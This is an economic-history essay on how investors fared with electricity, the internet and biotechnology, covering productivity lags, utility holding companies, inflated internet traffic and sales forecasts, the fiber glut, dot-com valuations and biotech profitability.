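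### The dynamo and the computer

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had spent heavily on computers for two decades, yet productivity had grown more slowly since the early 1970s than before. This mismatch became known as the Solow productivity paradox.

David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo. Edison's New York station was then eighteen years old, and electricity had made little difference to factory output. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labor and capital) grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. David calculated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for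 about half of that acceleration. He argued that businesses would have to reorganize their work before they saw much benefit from computers, as factories had with electricity.

Over the next few years, he seemed to be right. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade before slowing again.

The productivity surge of the 1920s is well established. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few separate inventions. They also left out the war years to check that the war had not distorted the comparison. Output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

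Electricity's share of the surge is harder to determine. David and Wright themselves reject a purely technological explanation. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, adjusted for inflation, was 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to save labor, whatever powered their machines. They also became choosier in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. Because higher wages and unit drive arrived together, and each made the other more worthwhile, national statistics can't cleanly separate their effects.

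Other researchers have questioned whether electricity was as unusual as David's account implies. In a 2004 article, *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?*, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that electrical patents of the 1920s had fewer citations than patents in other industries, from a narrower range of fields. But patents are a poor record of factory layouts, which produced much of the gain from electricity. A separate objection is that computers were not especially slow to raise growth. Economic historians who compared the two technologies at similar ages concluded that computers had added at least as much to American growth as electricity had. On this view, economists had expected too much of computers.

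The two cases also give only a rough idea of how long a lag to expect. Electric motors took about 36 years after their first use in a factory to supply half of factory power. Manufacturers spent most of that time replacing buildings and waiting for cheap power from utilities, so a technology that needs neither could spread much faster.

### Cheap power and the utility companies

Once factories bought their electricity instead of generating it, utilities had an enormous and growing market. But state commissions regulated their prices, so their profits did not grow in proportion to the value of electricity to customers. A commission generally let a utility charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a fair return on its invested capital.

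Suppose a utility has $100 million invested, spends $20 million a year on running costs and is allowed to earn 7 percent a year on its investment. It can collect $27 million a year from its customers. If better turbines cut its running costs to $10 million, the commission will eventually lower the amount it can collect to $17 million, so its profit stays at $7 million and the customers get the whole saving. The utility can increase its profit only by investing more capital, or by keeping some of the saving until the commission lowers that amount.

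This made utilities safe investments, and in the 1920s promoters sought higher returns from them by using borrowed money and holding companies, which own shares in other companies. In the same invented case, suppose that bonds and preferred shares, which pay a fixed amount, supply $80 million of the capital and cost $4.4 million a year. That leaves $2.6 million for the owners of $20 million in common shares, a return of 13 percent. A holding company then buys all the common shares with $6 million from its own shareholders and $14 million borrowed at 6 percent. After $840,000 of interest, its shareholders earn $1.76 million, a return of 29 percent on their $6 million.

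If the utility's profit then falls by 30 percent, from $7 million to $4.9 million, only $500,000 reaches the holding company, which is too little to pay its interest, although the utility is still profitable. The largest groups stacked several holding companies, so a much smaller fall in profit could ruin the company at the top.

Samuel Insull, Edison's former private secretary, built one of the largest of these groups. He ran Chicago's electricity company from 1892 and made it a model of cheap, large-scale supply. His holding companies borrowed heavily against the shares they owned, and when share prices collapsed after 1929, those shares no longer covered the loans. In April 1932 the two most important holding companies, Middle West Utilities and Insull Utility Investments, went into receivership. The Chicago company survived. American households used more electricity in 1932 than in 1929,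 so a forecast of rising household demand would have been right. Investors who bought the holding companies' shares because of such a forecast still lost nearly everything. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the big holding company groups.

The Dow Jones Utility Average did not return to its 1929 peak until the mid-1960s, about ten years after the industrial average had passed its own. This comparison somewhat understates how well utility shareholders did, because it leaves out the large dividends that utilities paid.

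Britain provides a cleaner comparison between the companies that sold electricity and those that made the equipment. None of the equipment makers of 1882 ended up making money for its shareholders. The supply companies that towns bought out before 1914, under the clause that financiers had blamed for the crash, returned an average of 9 percent a year, compared with about 6 percent for British shares generally. The 2020 version of *Shorting the Future* gives a higher average of 12.8 percent, weighted by purchase price, but that figure leaves out three companies that towns bought from liquidators and whose shareholders got nothing.

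Equipment makers did better abroad. Kennedy and Delargy note that by 1912 the leading ones were among the largest industrial companies in the world. General Electric was in the Dow Jones Industrial Average continuously from 1907 to 2018, but an investor in the early 1880s would have had to pick its predecessors out of dozens of companies making similar claims.

### What a delay costs

Delay reduces the present value of a profit even if the profit arrives in full. At a discount rate of 8 percent, profits of $1 billion a year forever are worth $12.5 billion one year before the first payment. If the first payment comes in year 5, they are worth $12.5 billion ÷ 1.08^4 today, or about $9.2 billion. If it comes in year 25, they are worth $12.5 billion ÷ 1.08^24, or just under $2 billion. The 20-year delay divides the value by 1.08^20, which is about 4.7.

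The effect of a delay on present value depends heavily on the discount rate. The same delay divides the value by 2.7 at 5 percent and by 9.6 at 12 percent, and investors in an unproven technology usually want a rate closer to 12 percent. At 8 percent, an investor in 1882 who foresaw the electrified factories of 1925 should have paid less than four cents for each dollar of profit those factories would earn in 1925.

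A market can also grow while investors wait. The capacity of electric motors in American factories grew by about 15 percent a year from 1899 to 1929, well above a discount rate of 8 percent. If an early company's profits had grown at that pace, its shareholders would have gained by waiting. For its profits to grow that fast, the company would have had to survive the crashes, keep up with each new generation of equipment and hold its share of the market against later entrants.

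Patents were the main protection against those entrants, but they expired early in the adoption of electricity. Swan's company was the most successful of the British manufacturers of 1882. It merged its British business with Edison's in 1883, won its patent case and then enforced a monopoly on indoor electric lamps. By the end of 1892, its shares were worth about 50 percent more than investors had paid in. The Edison and Swan patents expired about a year later, when electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of American factory power. The merged company soon cut its dividend sharply, and by 1914 its ordinary shares were almost worthless.

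## From use to revenue: the record of the internet

The internet spread much faster than electricity had. It reached 50 million people within four years of opening to the general public, while radio took 38 years and television took 13, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (April 1998). By then about 100 million people were online. Forecasters who expected a very large number of users were right. Investors also needed to know what those users would buy, how much network capacity they would fill and how much profit anyone would make from them, and forecasts of these were much less reliable.

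### Online sales

Late in 1998 the research firm Forrester forecast that American households would spend $108 billion online in 2003, about fourteen times the 1998 figure of $7.8 billion. InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003* reported that nearly $30 billion of this would be travel and that the 1998 figure left out cars. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats* puts online retail sales in 2003 at $56 billion, which leaves out travel but includes about $10 billion of cars and car parts. Without travel and cars, the forecast comes to about $78 billion and the outcome to $46 billion, so Forrester was about 70 percent too high, a respectable result for a five-year forecast of such rapid growth.

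Forrester's next forecast, *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*, published in 1999, did worse. It was more than two and a half times the $69 billion that the Census Bureau first reported for 2004. By Forrester's own count for 2004, which RetailWire's *Online Retailing* gives as $145 billion, the forecast was only 27 percent too high. Because Forrester also measured the outcome, it could choose a broad definition of online retail for both the forecast and the count. It put online sales at nearly 7 percent of American retail sales in 2004, while the Census Bureau's figure was 1.9 percent.

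Some forecasts were too low. The Commerce Department cited $7 billion as a conservative estimate of online retail sales in 2000, and the Census Bureau later counted $29 billion.

Forecasts of trade between businesses are harder to score, because large companies had traded electronically since the 1970s. They used electronic data interchange (EDI), in which one company's computer sends orders and invoices to another's in a standard format, usually over a private network. In December 1998 Forrester predicted that American business trade on the internet would grow from $43 billion that year to $1.3 trillion in 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester: E-commerce in the Trillions by 2003* (1998). The Census Bureau counted $1.57 trillion of electronic trade between businesses in 2003, so the forecast looks slightly too low.

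The Census count includes EDI, however, and Forrester's evidently did not. In early 1998 analysts already put EDI trade at well over $150 billion a year, more than three times Forrester's total for the internet. In 2003 EDI made up 86 percent of electronic sales by wholesalers, excluding manufacturers' own sales branches. If the same share held for all electronic trade between businesses, only about $220 billion of the 2003 total was the new internet trade that Forrester was forecasting, and the forecast was about six times too high. This estimate is rough because manufacturers may have relied on EDI more or less than wholesalers did, and some EDI messages traveled over the internet.

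Forrester had been much closer in mid-1997, when it predicted $327 billion for 2002. Trade grew faster than expected over the next eighteen months, so Forrester raised its forecasts. In February 2000, a month before technology shares peaked, the research firm Gartner went further and predicted that world trade between businesses on the internet would grow fiftyfold in five years, from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004. InternetNews' *B2B Outlook in 2004* gives North America's part as $2.84 trillion. After a year of falling share prices, Gartner cut its 2004 world forecast only to $6 trillion and predicted $8.5 trillion for 2005, according to Pinsent Masons' *B2B e-commerce to reach $8.5 trillion in 2005*.

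The table compares these forecasts with the Census figures. The outcomes for business trade exclude EDI, assuming its share is the same 86 percent as among wholesalers. The last column shows how the score changes if EDI is included.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome | With EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail in 2000, cited by Commerce Department in 1998 | $7 billion | $29 billion | 0.2 | n/a |
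| Retail in 2003, Forrester in 1998 (no travel or cars) | $78 billion | $46 billion | 1.7 | n/a |
| Retail in 2004, Forrester in 1999 | $184 billion | $69 billion | 2.7 | n/a |
| Business trade in 2002, Forrester in 1997 | $327 billion | about $200 billion | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Business trade in 2003, Forrester in 1998 | $1.3 trillion | about $220 billion | 6 | 0.8 |
| Business trade in 2004, Gartner in 2000 (North America against US outcome) | $2.84 trillion | about $260 billion | 11 | 1.6 |

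Analysts disagreed even about how large online trade already was, so investors could find published figures to support a wide range of share prices. The Boston Consulting Group put American online trade between businesses at $1.2 trillion in 2000, according to InternetNews' *B2B E-commerce Seen Growing*, while Gartner put the worldwide total that year at $433 billion.

These figures all measure the value of online trade, not the revenue of internet companies. If a factory orders $1 million of steel through a website, the forecasters count $1 million of online trade, but the steelmaker receives the money, as it would have if the order had come by fax. The website's owner gets a small fee at most.

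### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

In 1997 the software company Inktomi quoted Michael O'Dell, the chief scientist of UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, as estimating that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. This estimate of current growth became the most influential forecast of the period. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002), Dreazen describes how analysts, journalists and two government agencies repeated the figure. One of the agencies, the Commerce Department, relied solely on UUNET's parent company, WorldCom, for it.

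Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^3.65, or about 12.5, in a year. By the autumn of 1998, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T's laboratories, had found a much lower rate. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that traffic was growing by about 100 percent a year, or doubling annually. They had exact figures up to 1994, when a government agency still ran the main American network, and estimated the later ones from the incomplete data that carriers and institutions released. The table compares the estimates in *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) with what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

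| December of | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | n/a |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Traffic had grown about ninetyfold in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought in the general public. So when O'Dell made the claim, it was nearly true of the recent past, but four years later it was wrong by a factor of at least a thousand.

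Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have had to move 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people then had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

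Part of the trouble was that people confused traffic with capacity. In 2010 Odlyzko told a mailing list of network engineers that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, and that he could not explain why so many people took this to mean the traffic of the whole internet. His reading is generous to some of the statements. In September 2000, for example, UUNET's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

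Engineers at the big carriers could see that the claim was false but did not correct it in public. According to Odlyzko's *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession, and others found the claim useful when asking their managers for money. Genuity, a smaller carrier, worried that if it admitted slower growth, people would think it was losing customers to rivals. Staff at AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. When Odlyzko showed them late in 2000 that it only doubled each year, many were disappointed, even though their own traffic was growing fourfold, which meant they were gaining market share.

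### From traffic to fiber

To companies that owned fiber-optic cable, the traffic claim implied unlimited demand. James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, cited it to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the supply of fiber in the United States could not keep up. More than a dozen companies built networks on the same expectation. They spent $35 billion in two years and laid 100 million miles of fiber around the world, according to *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (Deseret News, June 2001).

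The builders made two separate mistakes, as Odlyzko explains in *What caused the telecom crash*. They used far too high a growth rate for internet traffic, and they applied it to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet accounted for only 10 percent of that network's bandwidth. Companies' private data lines made up 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year, and telephone calls made up the other 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent. If bandwidth starts at 1, demand four years later is

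0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 4.0

which matches the fourfold growth that Odlyzko reports for the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. Over the same four years, the number of fiber miles grew fivefold. New equipment that sends many colors of light down a single strand also raised what each strand could carry a hundredfold. Potential capacity thus grew about 500-fold, or 125 times as much as demand. The builders were not being foolish if one accepts their premise. If internet traffic had really doubled every 100 days, the internet's tenth of the network alone would have needed about 2,500 times the whole network's bandwidth of 1997.

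Some engineers and executives also believed that new capacity would create its own traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko tested this on JANET, the British academic network, which doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998 and announced that users had quickly taken up the new link. But according to the daily records, traffic rose by less than a third, and the link went from almost 60 percent full on a normal weekday to about 35 percent.

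By 2002 companies were using only 2.7 percent of the fiber installed in the United States, according to the research firm TeleGeography. This figure overstates the waste, because it makes sense to lay spare fiber while a trench is open. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) put the cost of city networks at $1 million a mile or more, and much of that goes on digging. A clearer sign of the glut is that the price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65 percent a year for two years, to about an eighth of its earlier level.

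If a carrier's traffic doubles in a year while its price falls by 65 percent, its revenue falls to 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 times the previous year's. Its traffic would have to almost triple each year to keep revenue level. Carriers that had borrowed to build could not pay their debts on falling revenue, and most of the long-distance data companies filed for bankruptcy, including Global Crossing, 360networks and XO. WorldCom, which had also misstated its accounts by billions of dollars, filed in July 2002.

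Heavy use had never been a good guide to revenue in telecommunications. In 2000, American internet backbones carried at least thirteen times as much data as the country's cell phones. Yet revenue from internet connections was under $25 billion, about half the $49 billion people paid for cell phone service. A minute of speech takes very little data, but people were willing to pay a lot for it.

Estimates of the losses vary with what they count. The consultant Mark Bruneau found that American carriers spent at least $70 billion more from 1997 to 2002 than growth in demand warranted, according to Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*. Telecom shares lost far more, an estimated $2 trillion from a peak of $3 trillion, according to a *New Republic* article quoted by Blogcritics. Most of that $2 trillion was a change in what investors would pay for existing shares,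 and only the $70 billion measures money spent on cable and equipment that nobody needed yet.

The traffic claim was only one cause of the telecom boom and bust. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that the episode can be understood only in light of new technology and new regulation, which had opened the industry to competitors. Each entrant built its own network for the same customers, whereas a monopoly that overestimated traffic would have built a single oversized one.

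Customers gained most from the cheap capacity, since businesses and internet providers could buy long-distance bandwidth for a fraction of its cost. Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telecom services kept rising through the crash. Investors who bought networks after the crash also did well, because they paid much less than the builders had. After Level 3's shares had lost more than 95 percent of their value, a group that included Warren Buffett invested $500 million in the company so that it could buy weaker rivals. Later, companies that sent large amounts of data, such as YouTube (founded in 2005) and Netflix (which began streaming in 2007), could build their businesses on bandwidth that others had lost money providing.

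### What the share prices required

Investors in internet companies paid for profits that did not yet exist. By Nolan's figures, the 199 internet companies on Mary Meeker's October 1999 list were losing 30 cents on each dollar of sales, yet investors valued them at $450 billion. To earn shareholders 10 percent a year, the companies needed $58 billion of profit in 2009, which would take about $390 billion of sales at a 15 percent margin.

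In 2009 Amazon, eBay and Yahoo, three of the most successful internet companies of the 1990s, had combined sales of about $40 billion and profits of about $4 billion. The rest of the 1999 list would have needed to earn more than thirteen times as much as these three did. Google earned more than the three combined, but it did not sell shares to the public until 2004, so no buyer of the list owned it.

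By March 2000, just before the crash, the price was much higher. *A Rude Awakening* cites an estimate of $1.3 trillion for all American internet stocks. On the same assumptions, to justify that price the companies needed sales of about $1.1 trillion in 2010, a third of all American retail sales in 2003, online and in stores. Stock prices then crashed, and revenue also fell short. The crash alone would not prove that the earlier prices were unreasonable, because great uncertainty about future profits can justify a high price, as the economists Pástor and Veronesi have argued.

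The Nasdaq Composite, the share index that included most of these companies, peaked on March 10, 2000 and had fallen 78 percent by October 2002, according to Azizi Search's *Dot com bubble*. It did not close above that peak until April 2015. Adjusted for inflation, it first passed the peak in January 2018, by which time consumer prices had risen by about 45 percent. Neither date counts dividends, which were small. The index's recovery also overstates how well the companies of 2000 did, because much of the later rise came from companies such as Alphabet and Meta that joined after the crash.

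Amazon's shares fell 94 percent, from about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in September 2001, even though its yearly sales nearly doubled between 1999 and 2001. The company survived partly because it had borrowed about €690 million in February 2000, a month before the market peaked. It made its first annual profit in 2003, and its shares passed their 1999 high in October 2009. Someone who bought at that 1999 high and held until the end of 2025 would have had about 43 times their original investment.

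### Right but early

Defenders of the 1990s forecasts often say the forecasts were right but early, and for online retail this is largely true. Forrester's 1999 forecast put American online sales at $184 billion in 2004, and official sales passed that figure in 2011. In 2000, when many online retailers were failing, Forrester's *The Web and Web-enabled devices will generate $269 billion in sales* predicted that total for 2005, and the official figure passed it in 2014. At a discount rate of 12 percent, a seven-year delay cuts the present value of a profit by about 55 percent, so delay alone does not explain why some investors lost 90 percent or more.

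The defense does not work for the traffic claim, which described a growth rate that had already ended, but it works somewhat better for the fiber itself. If the three growth rates of 1997 had continued, demand would have caught up by about 2010 with the 500-fold growth in capacity. By then, most of the companies that built the networks had gone bankrupt or been sold, and newer equipment could do the same work for less.

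Investors who correctly predicted a company's growth could still earn a poor return, even if the company survived. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, increased its yearly sales from about $19 billion in 2000 to $57 billion in 2025 and was profitable for almost all of that time, but its share price did not pass its March 2000 peak until December 2025. Amazon's shareholders did far better, but in 2024 more than half of the company's operating profit came from renting out computing power, a business it did not have in 1999 and that no forecast of online retail included.

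Investors' returns depended heavily on the price they paid. Shares of internet companies that went public in 1997 were still 330 percent above their offering prices in November 2000, after months of falling prices, according to CNNMoney's *The $1.7 trillion dot.com lesson* (2000). But those 34 companies had raised only $1 billion. In 1999, 292 companies raised $24.1 billion, or 89 percent of the total from 1997 to 1999, so most of the money went in at the highest prices.

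Nobody seems to have published the return on all 199 of Meeker's stocks. With dividends reinvested, the S&P 500 index of large American companies grew about eightfold from October 1999 to the end of 2025. To match that, the $450 billion group had to grow to about $3.6 trillion, including reinvested takeover proceeds. Amazon, which was very likely on Meeker's list, was worth about $24 billion in October 1999, and its shares rose about 65-fold, so it would account for nearly $1.6 trillion of that total.

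For the group to match the index, the other companies, worth about $426 billion at the start, then had to grow almost fivefold. That is unlikely, because many of them failed and the largest internet company of 1999, America Online, merged with Time Warner to form a company that lost nearly $100 billion in 2002. The group as a whole probably trailed the index, although Amazon made the gap much smaller than the number of failures suggests. An investor who had put the same amount into each of the 199 stocks would have done worse, because a 65-fold gain on one of 199 equal holdings returns only a third of the total investment.

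## What success costs: the record in biotechnology

Price competition took away much of what internet companies hoped to earn, and innovators in general keep only a small part of the value they create. Drug makers are much better protected. A patent bars rivals from copying a drug for 20 years from filing, and perhaps 12 of those years remain after testing and approval. Insurers or governments also usually pay most of the price. In 2013 the biotechnology company Gilead could charge $84,000 for a 12-week course of its hepatitis C drug Sovaldi. Yet the biotechnology industry as a whole earned almost nothing for about thirty years, so weak pricing cannot be the only thing that keeps investors from profiting from a new technology.

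### Early prices and sales forecasts

Genentech, which made human proteins in genetically altered bacteria, was the first biotechnology company to sell shares to the public. On October 14, 1980, it offered a million shares at $35. By Genentech's account, the price reached $88 within an hour and closed at $71.25, which valued the company at roughly $530 million. Earlier that year, Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA* had put the combined paper value of Genentech and three rivals at just over $500 million. Pisano (2010) points out in *The evolution of science-based business* that Genentech had no product revenue at the time of the offering. Its first product, human insulin sold by the drug company Eli Lilly, came two years later, and the first product it sold itself came five years later.

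Genentech's co-founder Robert Swanson remembered buyers saying they would put the stock "in the drawer for our grandkids." James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, said in Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* in 1981, "I wouldn't buy gene-splicing stock for my grandmother." Over the next few months, Genentech fell to $37, and shares in its rival Cetus, which had sold for $23 in March 1981, fell to $19, according to Time's *Delay in the big lab payoff*. Zimmerman (1984), in *Trends in World Biotechnology*, blamed misleading publicity from companies trying to raise capital, and investors' own hopes. An analyst recalled in The Scientist's *Wall Street more bullish on biotechnology firms* that share prices boomed again in 1983 and then lost an average of 70 percent by 1985.

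Even so, Genentech's own shares did well for investors who held them. Adjusted for share splits, the offering price was $5.83, and by November 1987 the shares stood at $42.50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genentech Calls Approval by FDA of Heart Drug Biotech ‘Endorsement’*. Investors who bought at the offering price had about seven times their money after seven years, and those who bought at the first day's closing price had 3.6 times. Over the same period, shares in large American companies returned about two and a half times the original investment, including dividends.

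Forecasts of the industry's sales began badly and then improved. In 1981 the research firm International Resource Development forecast a market of at least $3 billion a year by 1990 for drugs made with recombinant DNA. The Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Sales May Hit $4 Billion by Mid-1990s* put actual sales of all biotechnology products in 1990 at $1 billion. Early in the 1990s, Brozek's *Early Investors Remain Bullish On Biotech* reported that industry analysts forecast revenue of $20 billion in 2000, while a White House council on competitiveness forecast $50 billion. The consulting firm Frost & Sullivan was more cautious, expecting the US market for biotechnology drugs to grow by 14 percent a year to $7.3 billion in 2000, according to The Pharma Letter's *Fast growth forecast for US biopharma*. The table extends that growth rate to 2003, a year for which Pharma Manufacturing gives sales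 by type of product.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA drugs in 1990, International Resource Development | $3 billion | $1 billion or less | 3 or more |
| Industry revenue in 2000, analysts | $20 billion | about $25 billion | 0.8 |
| Industry revenue in 2000, White House council | $50 billion | about $25 billion | 2 |
| Biotechnology drugs in 2003, Frost & Sullivan (extended) | $10.8 billion | $16.8 billion | 0.6 |

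The outcome for 2000 is the accounting firm Ernst & Young's count of American revenue, which includes research payments from drug companies. Product sales alone were lower and had reached only $22.7 billion by 2003.

Forecasters were less accurate about which industries the sales would come from. According to Houwink's *Perspectives of biotechnology* (1993), the consulting firm Arthur D. Little projected in the early 1980s that products would arrive in three waves, first in medicine, then in food and farming, and finally in basic chemicals. Each wave would last seven or eight years, and the third was due by 2000. In 2003 medicines and medical tests still made up 88 percent of American biotechnology sales.

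By the late 1990s investors had moved on to genomics companies, many of which planned to sell gene data or research tools instead of drugs. Maxygen sold shares at $16 in December 1999, and they were trading at nearly $44 the next day (Pihl-Carey, BioWorld). Celera, which raced a public project to read the human genome, was worth about $14 billion at its peak in early 2000. It read the genome but found few customers willing to pay much for the data, partly because the public project gave its own away. A medical testing company bought Celera in 2011 for about $670 million.

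### Thirty years of profits and losses

The best-known study of the industry's profits is *Science Business* (2006), in which the Harvard business professor Gary Pisano added up the accounts of publicly traded biotechnology companies from 1975 to 2004. Sales rose steeply, but operating income before depreciation came to roughly zero over the whole period, according to the summary in Ayoub (2007). The average company took 12 years after going public to make its first profit. Wilan's *The Benefit of Longer-term Biotech Deals* reports that combined income did not rise above zero until 2002 and was about $2.5 billion in 2004, on sales of just over $35 billion.

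Without Amgen, whose anemia drug Epogen was among the industry's first great successes, even that small profit for 2004 becomes a loss. Companies outside the ten largest lost more than $6 billion in total over the three decades. Private companies, which Pisano could not include, probably did worse.

Pisano (2006), in *Can Science Be a Business?*, estimates that the industry attracted more than $300 billion in capital in its first thirty years. A 10 percent return on that sum would be $30 billion a year, twelve times what the companies earned in 2004. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because much of the money had arrived only a few years earlier and was still paying for unfinished research.

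J. Leslie Glick, an adviser to company managers, made this point in a reply to Pisano in the trade magazine GEN (2007). American biotechnology companies spent $1.55 on research for each dollar of revenue in 1986, 83 cents in 1996 and about 26 cents in 2006. Net profit at the five largest companies that sold drugs rose from $1.8 billion in 2003 to $6.4 billion in 2005. On this reading, Pisano's data ended just as the investment began to pay off. Glick also noted that nobody called the semiconductor industry a failure when a few companies came to dominate it in much the same way.

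Later results support Glick on growth and Pisano on concentration. Public biotechnology companies had revenue of $123.1 billion in 2014, up from $89.8 billion in 2012, according to Ernst & Young figures that Plunkett Research quotes. The companies' combined net profit in 2014 was about $15 billion, but Gilead earned $12.1 billion, mostly from its hepatitis C drugs.

### The price of an approved drug

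Most of the missing profit went to research, most of which failed. When Boeing designs an airliner, it risks billions of dollars on whether airlines will buy the plane, but it knows the plane will fly. A biotechnology company usually can't know whether a drug works until after years of testing it on people. Intel had a product on the market within two years of its founding, whereas Pisano estimates that clinical trials alone add 5 to 10 years to a drug's development, and that many companies spend years before they have anything ready to test.

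Trials have three phases. The first mainly tests safety, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in a larger group. The industry's trade association, BIO, tracked thousands of drug programs from 2011 to 2020. It found that 52 percent passed the first phase, 28.9 percent of those passed the second, 57.8 percent of the remainder passed the third, and regulators approved 90.6 percent of the drugs that companies then submitted. Multiplied together:

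0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

About one drug in thirteen that entered human trials reached the market. Other studies, which used different samples and counting methods, found success rates of up to about 14 percent.

The price of a successful drug therefore has to cover the cost of a dozen failures. Using confidential data from ten large companies, the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that companies spent about $1.4 billion per approved drug, including spending on failures. The figure rose to $2.6 billion after adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated an average of $1.3 billion, including the cost of waiting. Their estimate was half as large because they used a different sample, drawn from the public filings of mostly smaller companies.

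Costs also rose for decades while the science improved. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called the pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backward. One of their explanations is that each new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010.

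By contrast, GEN quotes figures from Pisano showing that research spending per new drug fell between 1985 and 2004, from $2.0 billion to $1.2 billion at biotechnology companies and from $4.3 billion to $1.3 billion at large drug companies. The number of drugs launched varies a lot from year to year, so a comparison of two years is weak evidence against a sixty-year trend. The figures do support Pisano's finding that by 2004 small, specialized companies were hardly more productive than the large drug companies they had expected to overtake.

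Failure and delay reduce the value of a patent. In a hypothetical example, a company spends $1 billion on ten drug candidates, spread evenly over ten years, and one succeeds. From year 11, that drug earns $400 million a year for 12 years, until its patent expires. The profits total $4.8 billion, but at a discount rate of 12 percent they are worth only $798 million today. The research costs $565 million on the same basis, which leaves a gain of $233 million.

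If only 7.9 percent of candidates succeed, as in BIO's data, the expected gain shrinks to $65 million. Below about 7.1 percent there is no expected gain, even if the drug's price, market and patent stay the same. Investors who instead believe that 20 percent of candidates will succeed would pay up to $1,031 million for this research program, more than four times what it is worth.

If ten separate companies each develop one of these drugs, nine lose everything and the tenth returns 14 times the present value of its research. We can then infer little about the group's result from a typical company's. Swedroe reports in *Cracking the Code* that the median biotechnology stock has returned −15 percent a year, compared with 1 percent for the median American company. At −15 percent, $100 shrinks to about $20 in ten years.

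### Why shareholders did better than the companies

Pisano calculated that an investor who bought all 340 biotechnology share offerings from 1979 to 2000, and held each until January 2001 or a takeover, would have earned 15 percent a year. GEN compares this with 12.6 percent for the S&P 500 and 14.8 percent for the Nasdaq Composite, so the industry had apparently beaten the market despite having no profits.

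Part of the explanation is accounting. Companies must deduct research spending from profit immediately, even if the research produces a valuable drug. Suppose a biotechnology company spends $500 million on research over ten years and a large drug company then buys it for $2 billion. The biotechnology industry's accounts show a $500 million loss, the company's shareholders have made $1.5 billion, and all later profits from the drug appear in the buyer's accounts. Gilead got Sovaldi, its hepatitis C drug, through such a purchase. In 2012 it paid about $11 billion for Pharmasset, which had never sold a drug of its own, and Sovaldi's sales in 2014 were $10.3 billion.

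Large drug companies have come to depend on these purchases. Biotechnology companies or products accounted for 11 percent of sales of the world's 30 best-selling drugs in 2000 and 85 percent in 2018, according to Lo (2022) in *Can Financial Engineering Cure Cancer?* The definition is broad, since it includes biological drugs that large companies developed themselves. But large, established drug companies made most of the 2018 sales. By his figures, companies that had started in biotechnology sold at most 29 percent of the $150 billion of biotechnology drugs on the list.

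Buyouts can also deprive shareholders of later gains. The Swiss drug company Roche, which already owned most of Genentech, bought out the other shareholders at $82.50 a share in June 1999. Three weeks later it sold some of the shares back to the public at $97, and they closed that day at $127, according to CNNfn's *Genentech IPO soars* (1999). When Roche bought out the public again in 2009, it paid nearly eight times the 1999 offering price, adjusted for splits. Once a buyer takes over a whole company, the company's later gains also disappear from any index of independent biotechnology companies.

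The 15 percent also depends on the end date. January 2001 was less than a year after the genomics peak, and the Nasdaq Biotechnology Index roughly halved over the next two years. The end date also matters in a longer series. The index of drug and biotechnology shares in Financier Worldwide's *Global biopharma between stagnation and outperformance* (2015) doubled from 1996 to 2011, or less than 5 percent a year, and then more than doubled again in four years.

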